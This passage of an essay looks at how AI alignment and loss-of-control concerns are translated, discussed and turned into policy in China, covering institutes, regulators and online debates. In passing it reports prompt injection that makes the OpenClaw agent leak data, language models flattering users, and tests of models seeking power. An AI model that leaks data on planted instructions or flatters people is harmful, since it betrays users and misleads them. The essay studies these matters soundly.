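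Gemini also didn't fully explain the jokes. The practitioner calls the Transformer, the design behind most language models, 船司伏魔 (chuán sī fú mó). Gemini suggested the translation "Ship's Master Subdues Demons" and noted that the phrase might be sarcastic, but didn't mention that the syllables imitate the word "Transformer". It also didn't explain the tag "[doge]" after the estimate that OpenAI could lead by ten years at most. On Chinese platforms this dog emoji usually marks a remark as a joke, so the estimate may be less serious than it looks in English.

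Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Readers can also ask a model to explain a pun, but only if they notice it.

### Whether to translate at all

In 2022 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, asking whether there was a Mandarin equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language introductory course. The user suggested that somebody could translate the curriculum if there wasn't. Another user considered this much more urgent than translating general texts on effective altruism. Someone interested in doing good has to accept several further ideas before wanting to work on alignment, and a Chinese reader who did would find almost nowhere to learn how. Books can't fully solve this, because a student who finishes *Human Compatible* still needs exercises, recent papers and people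 to discuss them with. The tutorials on the Peking University team's website fill part of the gap.

The best-known argument for delaying translation is about effective altruism as a whole. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd (2018) drew on his experience promoting the movement in the West and about a year of living in China. Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, complained that many people still thought it mainly recommended earning money to give away, despite its repeated denials. He called this "lock-in" and thought the danger was especially high in China, because a bad first impression could also lead to censorship.

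He gave examples of how literal translation can go wrong. The first Chinese term for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*.

The term for alignment can cause similar trouble. Here are two translations of an invented English passage: "We do not yet know how to align a superintelligence. A misaligned system may still seem helpful in tests."

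| Chinese version | Back into English |
| --- | --- |
| 我们还不知道如何对齐超级智能。没有对齐的系统，在测试中也可能显得乐于助人。 | We do not yet know how to line up superintelligence. A system that has not been lined up may still seem eager to help in tests. |
| 我们还不知道怎样让超级智能按人的意图行事。目标有偏差的系统，在测试中也可能显得乐于助人。 | We do not yet know how to get superintelligence to act as people intend. A system whose goals are off may still seem eager to help in tests. |

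The first version keeps the technical term, so an interested reader could search for 对齐 and find the Peking University survey. But employees of Chinese internet companies also use 对齐 for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, and some of them might associate it with tedious meetings. The second version makes the danger clear to a newcomer, but it limits alignment to following people's intentions, leaving out their values, and gives the reader no term to look up. A good translator would probably explain the idea once, as in the second version, and then use 对齐.

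Todd proposed starting with personal conversations instead. He wanted people who knew both the local culture and the movement to build a group of about 100, test written material on them, and only then publish it. The material might quote Mozi, an ancient Chinese philosopher who taught universal concern for others, where an English text would quote Peter Singer. Todd made an exception for books, academic articles and podcasts aimed at small audiences, so his argument is compatible with a Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, as one reply to the 2020 question about the book pointed out.

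Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but doubted that a group could remember its ideas without something to read. Wang suggested having professional translators work on a small set of core texts, but acknowledged that the first members would probably be elite students and urban professionals who could read them in English. Wang also worried that personal outreach might be unsafe. Missionary friends had said about ten years earlier that the police watched their meetings closely and sometimes harassed them. Wang thought a published article might therefore attract less suspicion than a recruiter.

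Another participant in the 2020 discussion objected to translation because they seemed to fear that alignment research would let China build AI shaped by its own values. The reply was that nobody gains from a machine its makers can't control, just as nobody gains from a bridge that might fall down. This is a good reason to share warnings about loss of control, but it is less convincing for techniques that make a system obey its owner, because people who fear the owner may not want those techniques to spread.

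Todd later became more favourable to expansion, though he still wanted a capable team of native speakers in place first. Open Philanthropy cited this change when it rejected his earlier advice to hold off on languages such as French and Japanese, but it shared his caution about politically sensitive ones.

His warning about outdated texts applies well to alignment. The practitioner complained that the book behind Liu's definition had not foreseen large language models, so Liu was judging the field partly by an old description. But waiting is a much weaker option now than in 2018, because AI Era can summarise an English essay within a day. If nobody publishes a careful translation, readers will get their first impression from that summary.

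### From Chinese into English

Far fewer English speakers can read the Chinese side of the discussion, and newsletters do much of the translation. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* briefly previews ten recent Chinese articles on AI and lets subscribers vote on which one to translate in full. This is an efficient way to choose, but it favours subjects that already interest foreigners and could pass over something more important, such as a dull standards document.

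Zilan Qian publishes articles that she thinks should reach readers outside the Chinese internet. She used AI to translate Wang Huanchao's essay against value alignment and added highlights and footnotes herself. She tells readers that she doesn't work in the field and can't judge how fair all of his criticism is. A reader had to ask her for a link to the original, which anyone checking the AI translation would need.

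Others do more of the rewriting by hand. For *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer considers AI insufficient for transcribing conversations with people in Chinese technology, and spends hours editing, restructuring and researching each one. This makes the conversations easier to follow but the speakers' exact words harder to recover. The East is Read, another newsletter, reduced this risk by having the investor Bob Chen check its English version of his article, *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*. Chen had first published the article on his WeChat account as a Chinese counterpart to an American scenario about AI and the economy.

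Machine translation also lets Chinese writers address foreign readers directly. Ai Chen wrote *What a Beijing Screenwriter and Several AIs Found While Studying AI Safety* (2026) in Chinese, translated it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the post, he describes himself as a 46-year-old screenwriter who has never left China and doesn't speak English well.

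Ai Chen compares today's AI to water collected from every source, clean or filthy, and then filtered. He would rather start with cleaner data. People who prepare training data often give each text a single score, but he wants to judge separately whether its facts are right, whether its reasoning is sound and whether it is honest about what it doesn't know. He proposes to test this on a small model trained half on Chinese and half on English. The three questions are sensible, and a small experiment could show whether separating them helps.

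Translation did not bring him the colleagues he was looking for. In about two and a half months he had posted 57 papers online, on subjects from physics to taxation. People had downloaded some of them, but nobody had written to him. He had seven or eight AI models discuss his ideas instead, and reports that several of them called his philosophy consistent. This is weak support, because language models tend to flatter their users, which Ji and colleagues list as an alignment failure. An informed human reader could also have corrected his claim that no existing model was trained on equal amounts of Chinese and English. Researchers at Tsinghua University, in his own city, had released such a model, GLM-130B, in 2022.

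## Links between online discussion, safety researchers and policy

Ai Chen found no collaborators, although several institutes in his city work on AI safety. Their researchers could explain their work on WeChat, Zhihu or Bilibili, and the institutes could recruit there. Online arguments might also influence officials. There is good evidence that officials react to online anger and try to steer discussion. There is much less evidence about what the institutes post, and almost none about their recruitment there.

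### The institutes and their public channels

The table lists seven organizations that work on AI safety or ethics and also address the Chinese public in some way. Its examples come from Chinese coverage, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), and *AI Safety in China #26*, a spring 2026 issue of Concordia AI's English-language newsletter.

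| Body | Work on AI safety | Known contact with a Chinese public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concordia AI | Tests models, writes reports and organises forums | An account on Zhihu; the magazine Caijing cited its work on OpenClaw in 2026 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tests models | A panel on AI safety at its 2024 conference |
| Zeng Yi's institutes | Test models; released a security audit tool for OpenClaw in 2026 | Chinese commentary on his April 2026 panel with Bernie Sanders |
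| Peking University alignment team | Studies and explains alignment methods | A survey in Chinese and a website with tutorials |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models; its director leads a national standards group | The director's talk at a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 |
| Tencent Research Institute | Writes about AI policy and ethics | Wang Huanchao's 2026 WeChat essay against value alignment |
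| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese institutes abroad | A session at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai |

Of the seven institutions, only Concordia AI and the Tencent Research Institute have a documented presence on Zhihu or WeChat, and none has a documented series of Bilibili videos. The other five may well post on Zhihu or WeChat. Most Chinese institutions run a WeChat account, but researchers writing for policy readers abroad have little reason to list its articles.

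Staff at other universities do explain foreign safety research on WeChat. Liu and Yuan (2026), research assistants at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, first published *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* there. They asked whether people had become any safer since the first edition of that report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Such articles are probably common, since researchers wrote nearly half of the older WeChat articles on AI ethics. But nobody seems to have counted how many come from safety institutes, or how many people read them.

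Follower numbers would be a poor substitute, because people may follow an account for reasons unrelated to its content. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when the temperature was over 38°C. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the event, she describes company booths that gave her cold water if she followed them on WeChat.

Concordia AI does much of its visible writing in English, including *AI Safety in China*, which had reached its 31st regular brief by 29 October 2026. In May 2026 the organisation reported that AI models were getting better at refusing to help with misuse, but that their safety against loss of control had stagnated. That finding would interest many of the Zhihu users who argued about *AI 2027*, but there seems to be no record of how many Chinese readers it reached.

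The China AI Safety and Development Association is even more clearly aimed at foreigners. It launched in Paris in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other countries have set up. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff or a budget, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. In June 2025 its website seemed to exist only in English. A month later the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), so it has since addressed an audience in China too.

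The Association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts 发展 (development) first. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be meant to stress safety abroad and development at home. The proposal the Association distributed in Paris in both languages gives this idea only limited support. Both versions mention AI systems that could threaten human existence (生存性风险), but the English version calls for joint action against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese version mentions only false information. The drafters may have found it awkward to mention manipulating public opinion in Chinese because guiding public opinion is official policy in China, though one missing phrase is thin evidence. The English version also changes from "safety" to "security" when it discusses research networks, while the Chinese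 uses 安全 for both.

People connected with the Association have been blunter in person. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

### How foreign ideas and public anger reach regulators

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he looks for the source of each requirement in two early sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and on AI-generated media. He concludes that Party leaders set general priorities, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers shape most of the details.

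Outside experts can influence AI regulation partly because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has long experience of controlling content but relatively few AI specialists. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. An academic who follows foreign research can therefore bring an idea to the people writing a rule without first persuading the public.

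Journalists also bring in foreign ideas. Nearly all of Chinese state media's early articles about deepfakes cited American research. In February 2019 an internet user called Face Change Bro (换脸哥) replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and Beijing Youth Daily's article about it cited a video by Sheehan's think tank on how countries should deal with deepfakes. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee announced amendments to the civil code that would ban this kind of misuse of a person's likeness.

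The Tencent Research Institute provides the best example of a company's influence. The usual Chinese term for deepfakes was 深度伪造, "deep forgery". In a May 2020 report, the institute argued that this term was unscientific and unfair to the technology, and proposed 深度合成, "deep synthesis", instead. Tencent makes games and films, so it had good commercial reasons to prefer a friendlier word. State media had never used the new term before, but the CAC put it in the title of its draft rules in January 2022. Sheehan could not find out exactly how the term reached the draft.

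The change may also have backfired. "Deep synthesis" covers far more than fake videos, and the rules used the term in its broad sense, so they also applied to AI-written text and image enhancement. The choice between 对齐 (alignment) and 失控 (loss of control) could similarly affect what officials examine. A rule about alignment would direct them to how a company trains its models, and a rule about loss of control to whether anyone can stop the system.

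Public anger had its clearest effect in food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long article about riders who ran red lights because an algorithm gave them too little time. It drew on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders and often cited American scholars. The article went viral, and state media joined the criticism. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms later required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

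The evidence of influence is strong. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to the requirement. The requirement also had little to do with online content, the CAC's usual concern, so it is hard to see why else the rules would include it. An engineering manager at one delivery company told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, though riders seem to have remained under heavy pressure.

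Readers' anger on the riders' behalf helped to change a regulation, but the authorities were much less receptive when riders organised themselves. Police often detained strike leaders, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021.

### The Wuhan robotaxis

A later dispute in Wuhan was more about AI replacing people. In 2024 Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service, Radish Run (萝卜快跑), in the city. In late June a local taxi company published a letter about its drivers' falling incomes. Sheehan notes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but online readers focused on the passages about robotaxis. The taxi company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking someone's livelihood.

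About two weeks later, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Opinion on the accident was divided because the pedestrian was jaywalking and was not seriously hurt, but the argument about livelihoods became one of the top trending topics on Chinese social media.

Sheehan also heard that taxi drivers had held a kind of strike, repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system could hardly function. He searched for a record and found none. The story may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention of the strike, though he thinks that would be unusual.

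Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told him that the dispute had made officials take job losses, and the public's fear of them, seriously. Concern about jobs also rose in his own small surveys over the same period. In early 2024, about 12 people who advise the government and companies ranked jobs sixth among seven AI risks. In early 2026, a similar group ranked jobs second, almost level with misinformation.

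Official documents also changed. The 2025 AI+ plan called for assessments of how AI applications might affect employment, and a national standard soon gave companies guidance on conducting them. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures on AI and jobs, and in March the new five-year plan mentioned the problem of AI's effect on employment.

The dispute probably contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much. The documents came more than a year later, when many young people could not find work and many employees had taken pay cuts, so officials would have had reason to worry about jobs even if nobody in Wuhan had complained. Policy advisers may also remember one vivid episode better than a slow change in opinion. The evidence is weaker than in the delivery case, where a specific requirement in a regulation matches a specific complaint.

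The Wuhan case is relevant to loss of control mainly because it shows that officials can notice an argument about AI that starts online. It is weak evidence that they would respond to a Zhihu thread about superintelligence. The taxi drivers were already losing income, could blame a particular company, and might act together, which worries the Party. People who fear a future superintelligence have no comparable loss to point to. Sheehan's 2026 survey also gives little sign that the policy advisers shared this fear. Catastrophic risk was one of the options, but jobs and misinformation came far ahead of everything else.

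Concern about loss of control reached the government mostly through experts, and viral posts played almost no part. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, trace the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory committee under Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Zeng and others signed an international statement on extinction in May 2023, and China joined the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, that November. By the time the Association launched, these experts had spent years building contacts with officials and foreign scientists.

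Experts still have more direct access to policymaking than the public does. In March 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up an AI safety working group led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, he called on the group to anticipate risks from the most advanced AI. Zhou can put loss of control on the agenda even if the topic has not trended on Weibo.

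The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a better test of whether online concern about loss of control affects policy. On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, less than two months after the incident. But state-led accounts had promoted many of the hashtags, so the online discussion may have reflected official interest rather than caused it. The regulator could also have learned about the incident from its own experts.

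### How officials steer the discussion

Under the recommendation rules, platforms must intervene by hand in "hot topics" and "top searches" so that what they promote fits mainstream values. The rules grew out of a conflict with Toutiao (今日头条), a news app that chose articles by algorithm. In 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, said it needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The People's Daily replied that algorithm-driven platforms needed editors-in-chief even more. In 2018 the CAC made app stores block new downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

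A list of trending topics reflects both what users read and what the platform chooses to promote. If "AI out of control" appears at the top, many users may be worried, or officials may find the story useful. A researcher would need the platform's internal records to separate the two.

Official warnings can also reach a large audience, as they did when OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make the agent leak data. It also warned that the agent might misunderstand what its user wanted, which is a simple case of misalignment. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on this warning more than 100,000 times, according to Concordia AI. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册), a joke about OpenClaw's lobster mascot, and the phrase passed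 one million views on Xiaohongshu.

Forwarding takes a little more effort than opening a page, so these figures are good evidence that the warnings spread widely, but they do not show that people followed the advice. The warnings presented the agent mainly as a security problem, which may have encouraged readers to think more about stolen passwords than about whether an agent does what its user wants.

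State media also try to influence the public mood. A People's Daily commentary argued that AI was not taking people's jobs. In an article on the OpenClaw craze, Science and Technology Daily wrote that AI must be "controllable" (可控) and used the same word for public anxiety about technology. It sensibly asked companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and platforms not to promote posts telling people they will fall behind without it.

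Academics play a smaller part, though state media can amplify their work. In early 2026, legal scholars linked to the China University of Political Science and Law published an article listing ten research topics for AI law. It warned that more capable AI brings "systemic and extreme" risks, including loss of control. State media republished it widely, so people who would never look for a paper on alignment may have read about these risks there.

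### A bleak assessment from 2023

In April 2023, the Chinese writer who had begged foreigners not to translate Yudkowsky's novel also described AI safety in China as bleak. The writer thought Concordia AI was the only significant group, and that it worked only on building the field. One other group did technical work on alignment, funded entirely by its founder. The AI safety forums the writer had found consisted mostly of foreigners and Chinese people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. The writer saw no AI safety field in China after more than five years of effort by Chinese effective altruists, and expected none in another five.

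One reader objected that the writer gave almost no sources. Another, who had given the Sanlian Life Week interview on AI safety, agreed with part of the account but thought opinion in China was more varied. This reader knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good, and reported only positive comments on the interview. The founder of the small technical group also replied, confirming that money was short but saying that the work was continuing.

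The claim that China had no field is out of date. In May 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups. Some of the papers tested whether models seek power or could help someone make biological weapons. Fewer studied how models work internally. Concordia AI has an interest in showing success because part of its purpose is to build up this field, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Still, generous counting could hardly explain the whole difference between one self-funded group and 11.

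Other accounts also describe growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about extreme risks. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published by Carnegie Council, a separate organisation, calls Chinese work on AI safety much more advanced than people generally appreciate. This statement is weaker support because it introduces an interview with two of Concordia AI's leaders. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), 17 Chinese companies endorsed safety commitments in early 2025.

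The writer had also scoffed at the idea that a Chinese scientist would take a few foreign researchers' warnings to a friend in the Politburo. Yao now gives such warnings in public, and Xi has sent him a letter praising his scientific work. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. DigiChina describes Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as his first known mention of AI loss of control, although The New York Times had reported similar words from a Party meeting earlier that year. Commentators at DigiChina doubt that China's leaders are referring to misaligned AI when they speak of loss of control.

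The writer's scepticism about motives has held up better. The writer thought that official statements about AI safety were public relations and that China really wanted to win the AI race. Singer and colleagues think that the government probably backed the Association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remained the priority at home. China and the United States began a dialogue on AI in 2026, but it is far short of the disarmament treaty that the writer thought foreigners were imagining.

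Loss of control also remains a low priority for many of the people who would have to act on it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger from artificial general intelligence but ranked it as medium to low because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain much support. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says the Chinese AI community thinks more about useful applications than about when superhuman AI will arrive, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

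In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its AI safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, and the first results dealt with whether AI agents on users' devices refuse harmful tasks.

### Who joins the field

The writer claimed that AI safety would never become a serious field in China without well-paid technical jobs. The writer's colleagues had found the subject interesting and said they might change jobs if a company paid enough, but then went back to what they were doing. The writer suggested salaries of $50,000 to $100,000 for researchers with doctorates.

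There is more paid work now, but much of it has little to do with alignment. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of firms that help others register AI products with the government, which had approved more than 6,000 companies. An employee who checks whether a chatbot gives forbidden political answers works in 安全 but may never study whether a model deceives its developers. Concordia AI expected to add seven people in spring 2026, including some for research and safety testing. ByteDance also set up a safety department that year, but it is unclear how much of its work concerns loss of control.

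There seems to be no published evidence that anyone entered safety research because of a Zhihu thread, a Bilibili video or a WeChat article. Concordia AI has not said how its new employees first heard of AI safety. Its early lecture series could have led some students into the field, but there are no published figures on attendance or on attendees' later careers. No survey of Chinese research fellows or course participants appears to cover these platforms.

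The Sanlian Life Week interview comes closest to showing a link between online discussion and safety research. After it appeared on WeChat, a few people contacted the interviewee to say they were interested in AI safety or effective altruism. The interviewee did not say whether any of them went on to study or work in the field.

Universities are a more likely route into safety research than online discussion. Tsinghua and Peking University have well-known AI researchers who work on safety, so students there can hear about the field from a teacher and then join a laboratory. Some of those students probably also read about alignment on Zhihu, and might not remember which came first. Institutes could learn a good deal by asking applicants where they first came across AI safety and what made them apply.
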